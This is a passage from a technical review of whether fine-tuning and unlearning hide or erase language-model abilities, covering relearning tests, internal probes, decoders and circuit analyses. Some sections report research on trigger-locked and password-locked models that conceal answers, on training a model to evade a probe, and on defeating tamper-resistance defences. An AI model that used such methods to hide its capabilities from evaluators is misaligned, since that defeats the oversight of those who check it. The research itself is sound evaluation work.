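Model A learns the unrelated skill at the normal speed, so its 4% savings are reasonable evidence that little of the few-shot ability remains. Model B learns the unrelated skill half as fast as the control. If it were equally slow at everything, it would need 10,000 steps to learn few-shot ability from scratch, which would put its savings at 52%. This correction is rough because damage may not slow every kind of learning by the same factor, but it is enough to make it unsafe to conclude that Model B's ability was erased.

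Model C is stranger because it takes more than twice as long to learn few-shot ability as a model that never had it, although it learns other things normally. The most likely explanation is an obstacle specific to few-shot ability. Fine-tuning may have given the model a strong tendency to ignore demonstrations, which further training has to undo before the model can improve. Savings depend on both what a model has kept and what obstructs relearning, so even large negative savings don't prove that the model has kept nothing.

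Some developers create such obstacles on purpose, to stop other people from retraining dangerous knowledge into a model. Deeb and Roger tested one method, Representation Noising, which is meant to scramble the activations that harmful text produces. By searching thoroughly over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as the same training gave the original model. Lee, Foote and colleagues, who made a bilingual model imitate one that knew no Korean, also tested Representation Noising and found that its resistance weakened considerably when they trained for 500 steps. Siddiqui and colleagues tried another method, Tampering Attack Resistance, on image classifiers, where it added no protection beyond that of ordinary unlearning.

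A resistant model can thus seem to have lost an ability until someone finds better training settings. The fair way to measure how much training recovery takes is to try several learning rates and use the successful run that needed the least training. The control needs the same search. Otherwise only the tested model benefits from a good learning rate, which exaggerates how much less training it needs than the control. Lee, Foote and colleagues did this, comparing the fastest relearning they could produce in each model.

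Their work also includes the best evidence that slow relearning can mean an ability was really removed. After using standard methods to suppress Korean in a model, they trained a new network with random weights to imitate its outputs. The new network kept the English but relearned Korean far more slowly than the suppressed model, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. It can't have inherited Korean hidden in the old weights, because it never had them. General damage is also an unlikely explanation, because the network had just learned English from random weights.

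They then tried intermediate cases, in which the student began as a mixture of the suppressed model and random noise:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × noise

α sets how much of the old model is removed, and β sets the strength of the noise. After mixing, they trained the student until it had regained at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance in English or had gone through the pretraining data once. The larger α was, the more slowly the student relearned Korean, and the relationship was roughly linear. Relearning speed therefore depended on how much of the old weights remained, as a measure of erasure should. The largest values of α brought the student close to the model that had never seen Korean.

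Siddiqui and colleagues found a compatible pattern in image classifiers, where networks resisted recovery better if unlearning had moved their weights further from the original. Networks trained with new methods that deliberately pushed the weights away resisted it even more. Ordinary fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, particularly with low-rank adaptation and small learning rates. This makes complete erasure of a few-shot ability less likely but doesn't rule it out, because in the small regression model a modest change to one block removed the comparison the ability depended on.

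### From facts to few-shot ability

None of these experiments measured savings for few-shot ability. The ones on letter counting, plot twists, Korean and arithmetic come closest because they tested abilities rather than facts. They show that an ability can survive in a model's weights after the model stops displaying it. The experiments on facts are more numerous and often better controlled, but their best design can't be applied to few-shot ability.

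Deeb and Roger could retrain a model on some birthdays and test it on others because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's. Few-shot ability has no such independent parts. A model that follows demonstrations to sort reviews does something very similar when it follows demonstrations to sort animals or news stories. Training on the first task should therefore help with the others even in a model that never had the ability. In symbol tuning, described earlier, training on some tasks with arbitrary labels improved models on other tasks with flipped labels. Deeb and Roger say that, for this reason, their method doesn't cover abilities such as coding, and few-shot ability is more general than coding.

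Testing on a kind of task held out of retraining only partly rules out new learning. Suppose researchers retrain a fine-tuned model on sorting tasks and test it on continuing number sequences, and its accuracy with demonstrations rises from 20% to 70%. The retraining contained no number sequences, but it may still have taught the model to look for a pattern in its demonstrations and apply it to the question. If a never-trained control rises from 20% to 65% after the same retraining, the retraining probably taught the fine-tuned model most of what it seemed to recover. If the control stays at 22%, the fine-tuned model must have kept something the control lacked.

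Researchers could also retrain the model on ordinary web pages instead of demonstrations, as Doshi and Stickland did for biology. The model is less likely to learn the ability anew this way, but with enough web text it eventually would, because models originally acquire few-shot ability from ordinary text, which is full of lists, tables and repeated patterns. Here too, the control has to go through the same training, and a short run is more informative than a long one because the model has less time to learn the ability from the text.

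Retraining with only twenty prompts, or only a hundred trainable parameters, may be too limited to teach the ability, but it may also be too limited to recover an ability that fine-tuning has hidden deeply. Researchers would do well to start with a very small budget of prompts or parameters and increase it for both the tested model and the control. If the tested model recovers the ability at a small budget and the control does not change, that is good evidence that the ability was hidden. If the two models improve together at every budget, the tested model has shown no advantage, provided that it learns unrelated skills at a normal speed and the researchers have tuned the training for each model.

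Suppose a fine-tuned model and a good control both need about 5,000 steps on prompts with demonstrations, both gain nothing from 1,000 steps on web text, and both learn an invented alphabet equally fast. Slow relearning would then be substantial evidence of erasure, much stronger than the failure of 300 prompts. A different kind of training data might still bring the ability back sooner, as women's names worked better than gibberish for Hu and colleagues. Anyone who suspects a particular kind of data can test it by training both models on it.

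## Does absence from the model's internal states show that the ability is erased?

Prompting and retraining test a model through its answers, but researchers can also search for an ability in the model's activations. If a model gets a question wrong but its activations still contain the right answer, the knowledge is probably hidden. If the search finds nothing, the knowledge may be gone, or the researchers may have looked at the wrong layer or used a method that can't detect it.

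Most searches of models' internal states have looked for facts, often ones that unlearning was meant to remove. Much of the internal evidence about few-shot ability comes from small networks that learned to use demonstrations and then stopped using them later in training.

### How a probe can mislead

Researchers usually examine a model's internal states with a probe, a small predictor that takes the model's activations as input. Suppose they want to know whether a model still holds the birthplaces of some invented authors. They ask it many questions about these authors and record the activations at one layer, perhaps 4,096 numbers per question. They then fit the probe to predict the correct city from these numbers. A linear probe gives each city a score, which is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, and picks the city with the highest score. Finally, the researchers test the probe on questions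 they didn't use to fit it. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

If the probe picks the right city out of four 80% of the time, the model may still store the birthplaces, or the probe may have learned them from its own training data. The activations nearly always identify the author, because the name is in the prompt. If questions about the same author appear in both the probe's training and test data, a large enough probe can learn to match her to the right city, even if the model never stored her birthplace.

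A control task checks whether a probe's accuracy comes from the model's activations or from the probe's own training. The researchers assign each author a random city, then train and test the same kind of probe on those cities. Suppose the original probe scores 80% on the real cities. If the new one scores 78% on the random cities, the original's accuracy could come almost entirely from its own training. If the new one scores 27%, which is close to guessing, the original's success must depend on something in the activations.

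Another remedy is to keep the probe small so that it can't memorise or compute much, but a small probe can also miss information that is there. For example, two activations, each either 1 or −1, might have the same sign when a review is good and opposite signs when it is bad. Multiplying them gives the answer every time, but a linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right.

Simple technical choices can also hide information. Dingeto's linear readout on Gemma-3 was correct in 38.9% of cases, because a few very large activations outweighed the rest. Putting all the activations on the same scale raised this to 73.5%. In a related model, gemma-2-9b, the readout worked best at layer 24 of 43 and did little better than guessing near the input or the output, so a researcher who examined only the last layers would have found almost nothing.

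A probe can also succeed by reading information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, researchers change the information in the activations and see whether the model's answers change. If removing it makes no difference, the model probably wasn't using it.

But the model isn't using a hidden ability, so this check can lead researchers to dismiss the evidence they are looking for. In the small regression model with the hidden ability, changing the internal entry that held the right answer would not have affected the output, yet that entry was the best sign that the ability had survived. The check is therefore more useful on the original model, where it can show that the information affected the output before fine-tuning.

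### Reading an answer the model conceals

Dingeto designed a probe that largely avoids the memorisation problem. It is based on the Concealed Information Test, in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger response to the true one. The version for language models, called Probe of Internal Recognition, uses multiple-choice questions. For each option j, it takes the activations x_j at the last token of that option. Over a set of questions that the model answers correctly under ordinary instructions, it computes

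w = average of (x_correct − average of x_wrong)

This gives a single direction, w, that separates right options from wrong ones. For a new question, each option's score is

r_j = x_j · w

and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises. If the four options score 0.2, 1.9, 0.4 and −0.1, the model recognises the second, whatever it writes.

Ten questions were enough to fit the direction so that it identified 82% of the answers that gemma-2-9b concealed. A direction fitted only on general exam questions also identified the right answers to questions about dangerous knowledge 80.3% of the time, and that accuracy can't come from fitting the direction to those answers.

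Dingeto tested the probe on deliberate concealment by training gemma-2-9b to answer correctly when the prompt contained a trigger and wrongly when it didn't. The probe found the right option 85% of the time on questions whose answers the model concealed, compared with 30% on questions the model couldn't answer. On a password-locked model that other researchers had built, the figure was 93%.

On questions with only two options, a probe can get such results for the wrong reason, by detecting which wrong answer the model is about to give and choosing the other. One probe scored 98.5% this way, but its accuracy fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The recognition probe passed the same test.

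Dingeto also checked whether the model uses the direction w. Adding w to the activations at a wrong option made gemma-2-9b choose that option in 18.9% of cases, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that raises the probability of the option's letter had no effect at the same place, so w does more than push the model towards a letter. This is good evidence that w influences the choice, but in most cases the model didn't switch. Removing w also didn't establish that the model needs it, so the answer may reach the output by other routes as well.

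After unlearning, the probe identified the right answer to questions about dangerous knowledge much less often, as the table shows. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains a model to make the answers it should forget less likely.

| Model and unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b, RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |
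| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 |

In Gemma and Qwen, unlearned facts scored almost the same as questions the models had never been able to answer, which scored about 0.35. Zephyr's scores for unlearned facts stayed clearly higher. Dingeto takes the drop in scores as evidence of erasure, meaning that no prompt can bring the knowledge back.

Another of Dingeto's results makes the fall harder to interpret. When RMU targeted only knowledge about cyberattacks in gemma-2-9b, the probe's score on that subject fell to 0.34, but its score also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry. The probe therefore lost about a third of its advantage over guessing on biology and about half on chemistry. Unlearning may have removed some of this knowledge by accident, or it may have disturbed the activations enough to make the probe less accurate.

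RMU could easily disturb a probe because it changes the activations themselves. If RMU had only added the same vector to the activations of all four options, each option's score would have changed by the same amount and the correct option would still have scored highest. RMU must therefore have weakened or rearranged the differences between the options. A probe that measures those differences along one direction can't distinguish weakening from rearrangement.

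### Recovering content with a trained decoder

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different kind of probe. They copied the unlearned model's output layer, which turns activations into probabilities for the next word, and trained the copy to read each earlier layer. This decoder writes out the answer instead of choosing from a list. They trained it on 80% of the material the model was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on the other 20%.

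When asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. The decoder at layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005, in all three cases. Across tests on invented authors, news articles and dangerous biology, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that decoders recovered substantial content from models whose own outputs revealed less.

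The contrast is greatest for passages that the models had memorised word for word. After NPO, a model's score for reproducing news articles fell from 56.3 to 0.3, yet decoders still recovered a significant amount of the text. Unlearning was much less successful on invented authors. The share of answers containing the correct information fell only from 26.7% to 18.6% after NPO, so it isn't surprising that more could be found inside the model.

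Reisizadeh and colleagues also explain mathematically how a model can hold information that never reaches its answers. The output layer computes a score for each word,

V = W R + b

where R is the last internal state and W and b are weights. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose that moving R along some direction v adds 5 to the score of every word. The probabilities don't change, so anything stored along v is invisible in the output, although a probe can read it from R. This shows that output and internal state can come apart, but not that unlearning makes them do so.

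Their theorem also uses a very generous measure of what a state contains: mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each question has one right answer, so a state that merely identifies the question has the maximum possible mutual information with its answer. This is true even if the model never learned the answer, because someone who knew it could look it up from the question. Erasure depends on how much of the answer the model itself supplies, but their bound for the internal states also counts what the question already determines. Their bound for the outputs leaves that out.

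### How both results can hold

The two studies overlap on Zephyr-7B, biology questions, RMU and NPO, but they use very different probes.

| | Dingeto's probe | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the right option from a list | Write the answer |
| What researchers fit | One direction | A full output layer, about 131 million weights for Zephyr-7B |
| Training data | Questions the model can answer | Most of the material to be forgotten |
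| Result for Zephyr-7B after RMU | Recognition falls from 0.91 to 0.46 | The decoder recovers more than it does after NPO |

They disagree less about Zephyr than their conclusions suggest, because even the simpler probe still found part of the knowledge there. RMU may have left the biology knowledge in the activations but changed its form. The simpler probe would then give a false negative, because the direction that normally marks the right option would no longer detect that knowledge, while a decoder trained on the altered activations could learn the new form.

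But the decoder may also give a false positive by supplying some of the content itself. The test on invented authors has 400 questions, 20 for each of 20 authors. If Reisizadeh and colleagues split the questions at random, about 16 of each author's 20 were in the decoder's training data. The decoder could have learned an author's country or best-known book from those 16 and used it to answer the other four. The decoder also starts with the model's own output weights, which already reflect which words tend to go together.

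Training the same decoder on a never-trained control would separate these explanations, but Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report one.

The stag party is stronger evidence than most of the other content, since the decoder is unlikely to have learned the year from questions about other events. But it is a single example, and a year within the right decade isn't very hard to guess. A random-label control like the one for birthplaces would help by showing how much the decoder can memorise.

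A model can be trained to evade a particular probe. Dingeto trained one that kept its ability while its recognition score fell to the level for unknown facts. Reisizadeh and colleagues use the same weakness in a new unlearning method, which trains a decoder to extract the forgotten content while training the model to make the decoder fail. For the stag-party question, the model answered 2012 and the decoder produced nonsense about Silicon Valley.

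Training on a small part of the forgotten material for 75 steps raised the model's score for reproducing the news articles from 0.9 after this unlearning to 26.8. The NPO model's score rose from 0.3 to 41.5. Making the content harder to decode therefore seems to have made recovery harder without preventing it. It is unclear how much of the 26.8 came from surviving knowledge, because the retraining taught the models some of the text directly. After another unlearning method, the same retraining raised the score to 73.2, above the 56.3 the model had reached before unlearning.

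### Looking for traces in the weights

Activations depend on the prompt, so a probe misses knowledge that none of the tested prompts activates. Researchers can avoid this problem by examining the weights. In a language model's feedforward layers, each unit adds a fixed vector of weights to the internal state when active. Passing this vector through the output layer shows which words it makes more likely. If the top words are "wand", "spell" and "wizard", the vector probably carries information about magic.

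Researchers have located vectors of this kind for hundreds of concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods worked mostly by stopping the models from using these vectors, and changed the vectors themselves very little. Deleting the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models much less vulnerable to prompts designed to extract it. This is strong evidence that the vectors carried the knowledge and that ordinary unlearning left much of it in place.

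Failing to find such a vector is weaker evidence. A model may spread a fact across many units, none of which points to recognisable words. The method also suits concepts much better than procedures. For example, a component that finds a matching demonstration and copies its label has no characteristic vocabulary, because the labels can be any words.

In the small regression model, the weights were clearer evidence than the activations, because anyone who knew what r did could tell from its value that the model still compared inputs. In a large language model, researchers can't look up the corresponding weights until they find out which components produce the few-shot ability.

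### What could be missing from a procedure?

Few-shot ability has no fixed content, unlike a fact such as an author's birthplace, because the right answer depends on the demonstrations. If "foo" labels good reviews in one prompt and bad reviews in the next, the same review needs a different answer each time. Finding "foo" in the activations would show little about the ability, since the word is in the prompt anyway. Researchers need to look instead for the steps that connect the question to the right demonstration and copy its label.

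The best understood example is a pair of attention heads called an induction circuit. Suppose the prompt is

```
otter foo cedar bar otter
```

A head in an earlier layer copies information about each word to the position of the next word, so the position of "foo" also records that "otter" came just before. When the model reaches the final "otter", the induction head, which is in a later layer, finds the position that records "otter" as the previous word and copies "foo" to the output. Sorting new reviews is more complex because the model must match texts by meaning, but it also depends on several parts working together.

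An ability can therefore be only partly absent from the model's internal states. If fine-tuning breaks the first head, the second has nothing to match against, so the model fails even though half of the circuit is intact. Looking only for the second head would suggest that the ability had survived, while looking only for the first would suggest that it was gone.

### What replaces the ability as it fades

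Researchers can watch such a loss happen in small networks. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer networks on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and a ninth to classify, and three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorise each character's label.

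To test how much the networks relied on the prompt, the researchers replaced the usual labels in test prompts with 0 and 1, assigned at random. Accuracy on these prompts rose and then fell, while performance on the training task kept improving. Unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, the training data never changed, yet the networks came to rely less on the prompt the longer they trained.

Singh and colleagues found indirect evidence that memorisation had displaced the use of demonstrations, though they didn't inspect the circuits. Wider networks, which had more room for both, kept the ability longer. So did networks trained with a penalty on large weights in the feedforward layers, which earlier work suggests store much of what a model memorises. Applying the same penalty only to the attention layers didn't help. These results don't show what remained of the ability after it faded.

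Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied a task in which the two strategies are easier to write down. Their two-layer networks read long sequences of ten symbols, where the chance of each symbol depends on the one before it. Each training sequence followed one of a fixed set of probability tables. A network can learn a new table from the prompt by counting. It estimates the chance that symbol j follows symbol i as

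(1 + number of times j followed i) / (10 + number of times i appeared)

If symbol 3 has appeared 40 times and symbol 7 has followed it 19 times, the estimate is 20/50, or 0.4. A network can instead memorise the training tables and use the prompt only to work out which one applies. This works better on the training tables and worse on new ones.

With a moderately large number of training tables, the networks first learned to count and later drifted back to the memorised tables. A weighted mixture of four simple algorithms, including counting and using the memorised tables, matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly throughout. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training tables from the networks' feedforward units after the drift, but not while counting dominated. This evidence, which they call preliminary, shows that the networks had stored the competing solution. It doesn't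 show that the counting circuit had disappeared, and neither does a near-zero weight for counting in the mixture, because the mixture describes only what the networks predict.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, offer a theory in which the ability would be entirely hidden. In their simplified model, the prediction is

f = α g + (1 − α) h

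where g is a memorised answer, h is an answer based on the prompt, and α sets how much each counts. As training data accumulates, g improves and α moves towards 1. The prompt-based part h continues to train on its own errors, so it can be as good as ever when it no longer affects the output. Setting α back to 0 would restore the ability immediately.

Chan and colleagues found the same overall pattern in an ordinary two-layer transformer with no such switch built in. They trained it on ten classes with one demonstration per prompt and tested it with shifted labels. After training on about a thousand examples, the network followed the demonstration, and its first attention layer focused on the demonstration's label. After about a million, it gave the memorised labels, and the same layer focused on the question. That change fits a network that no longer takes information from the demonstration,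 but attention patterns for 20 test prompts can't show whether the rest of the circuit could still use the label if the label reached it.

The loss also isn't inevitable. When Chan and colleagues made the inputs noisier, memorised answers became less reliable, and the ability didn't fade with any number of examples they tried, up to about a million. This supports the idea that the networks stop using demonstrations when memorised answers work better. It also means that the length of training alone doesn't determine whether the ability survives.

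The same researchers fine-tuned a language model, Gemini Nano 1, to memorise where eight people live. They then stated a different city in the prompt, for example that Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg, and asked where the person lives. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, while the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised one. But when the city in the prompt was Toronto, the fine-tuned model nearly always followed the prompt. It could clearly still use the prompt, even though it sometimes gave the memorised answer instead. This test used a stated fact rather than few-shot demonstrations.

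### Half a circuit left in place

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed internal evidence. The researchers gave two-layer, attention-only networks two labelled characters and a third to classify. As before, the networks learned to copy labels from the prompt and later stopped.

The final strategy still depended on the prompt. The network copied the label it had memorised for the character if that label appeared in the prompt, even next to the wrong image. When the label was absent, the network could hardly answer. Checking only whether the prompt affected the answer would therefore have wrongly suggested that few-shot ability had survived.

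The induction heads, in the second layer, kept doing almost the same job. When the researchers forced one of these heads to attend to a particular label, the output followed that label, so the copying step still worked. But the heads in the first layer, which had previously passed information from each image to the label after it, now attended mainly to their own position. As a result, the induction heads no longer received the information required to match the question with a demonstration.

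Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between stages of training. They took the second layer from the end of training, when the ability had faded, and put it into networks saved at earlier stages. Except for those saved near the start of training, these networks behaved almost as they had before the swap, including those that could still learn from demonstrations. The researchers also froze the first layer at a chosen stage and trained the rest as usual, and the network's behaviour stayed as it was at that stage. The changes in behaviour therefore came from the first layer.

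The surviving layer also helped with relearning. The researchers trained networks on prompts with randomly assigned labels, which memorisation can't solve. A new network made no progress for a long time, but one given the second layer and output weights from the end of the earlier training learned quickly. Under the working definition of erasure, the ability had left something behind, even though the network could no longer use it and one of its two essential parts had changed its function.

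But a useful second layer doesn't prove that a network once had the ability. Singh and colleagues also trained networks on data that rewarded only the final strategy, so they never learned to follow new labels. Second layers from the middle of that training, after about 10 to 32 million sequences, also helped a network learn from demonstrations, but earlier and later ones didn't. The faded network had a clear advantage over a late-stage control, but a control from the middle of training had a similar useful second layer without ever having had the ability.

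It is risky to treat an induction head as a sign of hidden few-shot ability, because the same head can serve a different strategy and can develop in a network that has never learned from demonstrations. To show that the ability is hidden, researchers would also have to find the rest of the circuit and show that its parts still work together when nothing interferes.

### Testing a fine-tuned model from the inside

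None of these studies looked inside a language model that lost its few-shot ability through fine-tuning, but the weight swap could also work on such a model, because the original is usually available. Suppose the original model scores 90% on sorting tasks with invented labels and the fine-tuned model scores 50%. If restoring three of the original layers raises the score to 85%, the damage is mostly in those layers. A researcher could similarly subtract a shift that fine-tuning had added across many weights.

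A swap can succeed even if fine-tuning erased the ability, because the old layers may supply what was missing, as restoring r did in the small regression model. Switching off the changed heads without putting the old ones back is more informative. If that alone raises the score to 85%, fine-tuning must have added an obstacle, since switching off a head supplies no missing computation. If only the original layers help, fine-tuning probably destroyed or redirected a necessary part.

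Before treating a negative result as evidence of erasure, researchers should show that the original model depends on the attention heads they identified, for instance by switching those heads off and checking that demonstrations no longer help. They should also run the same search on a model whose few-shot ability is known to be hidden, to check that the search can find a suppressed circuit. If it can, and it finds no working circuit in the fine-tuned model, the ability is probably not intact. The model could still have another circuit that the researchers missed, and any surviving parts could make the ability quicker to relearn.

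## Can one loss be partly hidden and partly erased?

Fine-tuning can hide some of what a model learned and erase some of the rest, so a single drop in accuracy may reflect both. The best evidence comes from experiments on facts, because researchers can check facts one by one.

### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance without a matching loss of knowledge. The researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They first trained a randomly initialized model on short biographies of 100,000 of these people. They then trained it to answer direct questions about people from this group, which taught it a way of answering but no new facts. Finally, they trained it on questions and answers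 about 20,000 new people.

In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the model still held the facts, Zheng and colleagues saved copies of it during training, trained each copy once through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. As in Deeb and Roger's birthday tests, the retraining couldn't have supplied the tested answers, so the model must have kept almost all of these facts. The recovery test was also stricter, because it required the whole answer to be right, while the figures for the drop counted only the answer's first word fragment.

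Zheng and colleagues explain the drop by separating knowledge from task alignment, the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of task. They argue that early training on the new people undid the alignment. As evidence, they report that the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had, while later steps changed them in quite different directions. Keeping the lowest layers fixed raised final accuracy on the first group from 11% to 44%. But both rounds of training used the same kinds of question, so it isn't obvious why the second would disrupt the way of answering taught in the first.

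Their formal definition also makes knowledge retention all or nothing, since a model retains its knowledge only if training on unrelated facts brings its error all the way back to the original level. Read literally, the definition would probably exclude the copy that scored 96%.

### Why old facts can disappear and return

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B, and split the possible answers to each question between the groups. For example, everyone in A came from one half of the cities and everyone in B from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half, with no further training on A or B.

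Accuracy on group A fell to 12% within about 50 steps, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then slowly declined. The new data contained nothing about A's people, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the initial drop. When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy declined only slowly.

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model that links a key, which stands for a question about one person, to an answer. The key of fact i is

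k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

where μ is a vector that all keys share, e_i is a random vector specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the shared part comes from common wording such as "The hometown of", and the specific part comes from the name. One set of weights turns each key into an internal state. A normalization step then rescales every state to the same length, and a second set of weights turns the result into a score for each possible answer.

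When the model trains on a new fact, the internal state of every other fact moves too, by an amount that depends on how much the two keys overlap. The random parts hardly overlap, so any old key and any new key overlap by about α. The state h_a of an old fact a therefore moves at the rate

dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together.

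The direction of this shared shift depends on the new answers. At first, the model's predictions for the new people are spread over both halves of the cities, but the right answers are all in B's half, so every new fact pushes towards B's half and the pushes add up. When the new answers in the simple model came from both halves, the old states still moved together nearly as far, but the push towards B's half was a tenth as strong. With all the new answers in B's half, the shift makes B's cities outscore A's for everyone, but it barely changes the old facts' positions relative to one another. When the transformer's accuracy on A had fallen to 12%, it still ranked the right answer first among A's answers for 86% of the facts.

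This shift happens much faster than the model can learn any single new fact. In the simple model, α was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts. The error shared by all the facts affected every state with a weight of 0.5, while each fact's own error affected its own state with a weight of 1/128, which is 64 times smaller.

Normalization later reverses the shift. Let s be the size of the shift and σ the size of the part of a state that is specific to its fact. Because the total length is fixed, the specific part shrinks to σ/√(s² + σ²) of that length, which is 45% when s is twice σ. Early in fine-tuning this helps, because the model is confidently wrong about the new people and the shift weakens its wrong answers. Once it has begun to learn the right answers, the shift weakens those instead. According to Palit and colleagues' equation, s grows when the following quantity is positive and shrinks when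 it is negative:

σ γ_shared − s γ_specific

γ_shared measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new questions over the model's current predictions, and γ_specific measures the same for the specific parts. γ_shared soon falls to about zero, because the shared direction can move predictions into B's half of the cities but not to a particular city within it. γ_specific starts negative and turns positive as the model learns the new people, which makes s shrink. Without normalization the second term disappears, and that version of the simple model never recovered the old facts.

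Erosion instead happens because the random parts of the keys overlap slightly, so each new fact also nudges each old state in its own way. No term in the equations reverses these nudges, and they accumulate as long as the model makes errors on the new facts. In the simple model, wrong answers about group A were twice as likely to match the answer to the new fact with the most similar key as the answer to a random new fact.

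### Separating the two parts

The change in the scores for an old fact can be split in the same way. If z_a(t) is the list of scores for fact a after t steps of fine-tuning, then

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

The common part c(t) is the average change over all old facts about the same attribute, such as birthplace. The fact-specific part v_a(t) is the rest of the change for fact a.

Suppose group A has only two people, Ana from Boston and Ben from Denver, and the new people are all from Miami. With invented scores, the common part is −1 for Boston, −1 for Denver and +5 for Miami.

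| | Boston | Denver | Miami | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before fine-tuning | 5 | 1 | 2 | Boston |
| Ana, after fine-tuning | 4 | 2 | 5 | Miami |
| Ana, common part subtracted | 5 | 3 | 0 | Boston |
| Ben, before fine-tuning | 1 | 4 | 1 | Denver |
| Ben, after fine-tuning | 0 | 1 | 8 | Miami |
| Ben, common part subtracted | 1 | 2 | 3 | Miami |

Fine-tuning makes the model give the same wrong answer for both people. Subtracting the part of the scores they have in common restores Ana's birthplace but not Ben's, because the part specific to Ben has shifted towards Miami. His birthplace, Denver, still scores higher for him than Boston does, so the model retains some information about it.

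In Palit and colleagues' transformer, subtracting the common part removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline. In a version with feedforward layers, it raised accuracy at the lowest point from 53% to 99%. This is strong evidence that the facts were hidden, because the same list of numbers is subtracted for every person and so can't supply the missing fact about where each one came from.

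Some wrong answers can't be attributed to just one of the two parts. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, the common part reduces that lead by 4, and the fact-specific part reduces it by 2. Neither would change the answer alone, but together they do, and removing either one would restore it. Palit and colleagues found that their transformers collapsed in much this way. The common shift left the right answers for old facts with only a small lead, and the fact-specific drift reversed that lead for many of them.

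### Editing the weights of a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model trained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 real-world facts, such as who manufactures a product, and fine-tuned the model on one of two kinds of new fact. One kind paired invented people with randomly chosen real employers, cities, countries and languages. The other kind was about real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

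With the invented people, accuracy on the old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then eroded, as in the small transformer. With the products, it fell and never recovered. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name is a clue to its maker, so the shared direction keeps helping and training never undoes the shift. An invented person's name gives no such clue. This explanation fits their equation but is tentative, since the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

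Palit and colleagues also tried to remove the shift by editing the weights. The change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The largest part is called the top singular direction. If all the new facts push the old ones the same way, that push should make up much of the largest part. They subtracted this part from the change in each of 112 matrices. As a control, they subtracted a random part of the same size instead.

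The table gives accuracy in per cent. Before fine-tuning, accuracy on the old facts was 87%.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, unedited | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, unedited | New facts, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
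| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

Removing the top direction restored many old facts in both cases, including facts the model had shown no sign of recovering. The random control changed nothing, so disturbing the weights by that amount doesn't by itself explain the gain.

### What a successful edit proves

To make this edit, a tester needs the weights from just before fine-tuning. The developer will usually have them, but an outsider often won't.

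The edit might also work by undoing the fine-tuning. Subtracting the whole change would restore every lost ability, hidden or erased, because it would bring back the original model. The edit lowered accuracy on the new facts, so Palit and colleagues checked whether it had merely moved the model back to an earlier point in its training. They compared each edited model with the unedited model at the point when the unedited one first reached the same accuracy on the new facts. In the product runs, when both scored 34% on the new facts, the edited model got 88% of the old facts right and the unedited one got 73%. When both scored 66%, the figures were 79% and 72%. Rewinding therefore can't explain the whole gain. The check is much less informative for the invented people at step 80, because the model had learned almost nothing that rewinding could remove.

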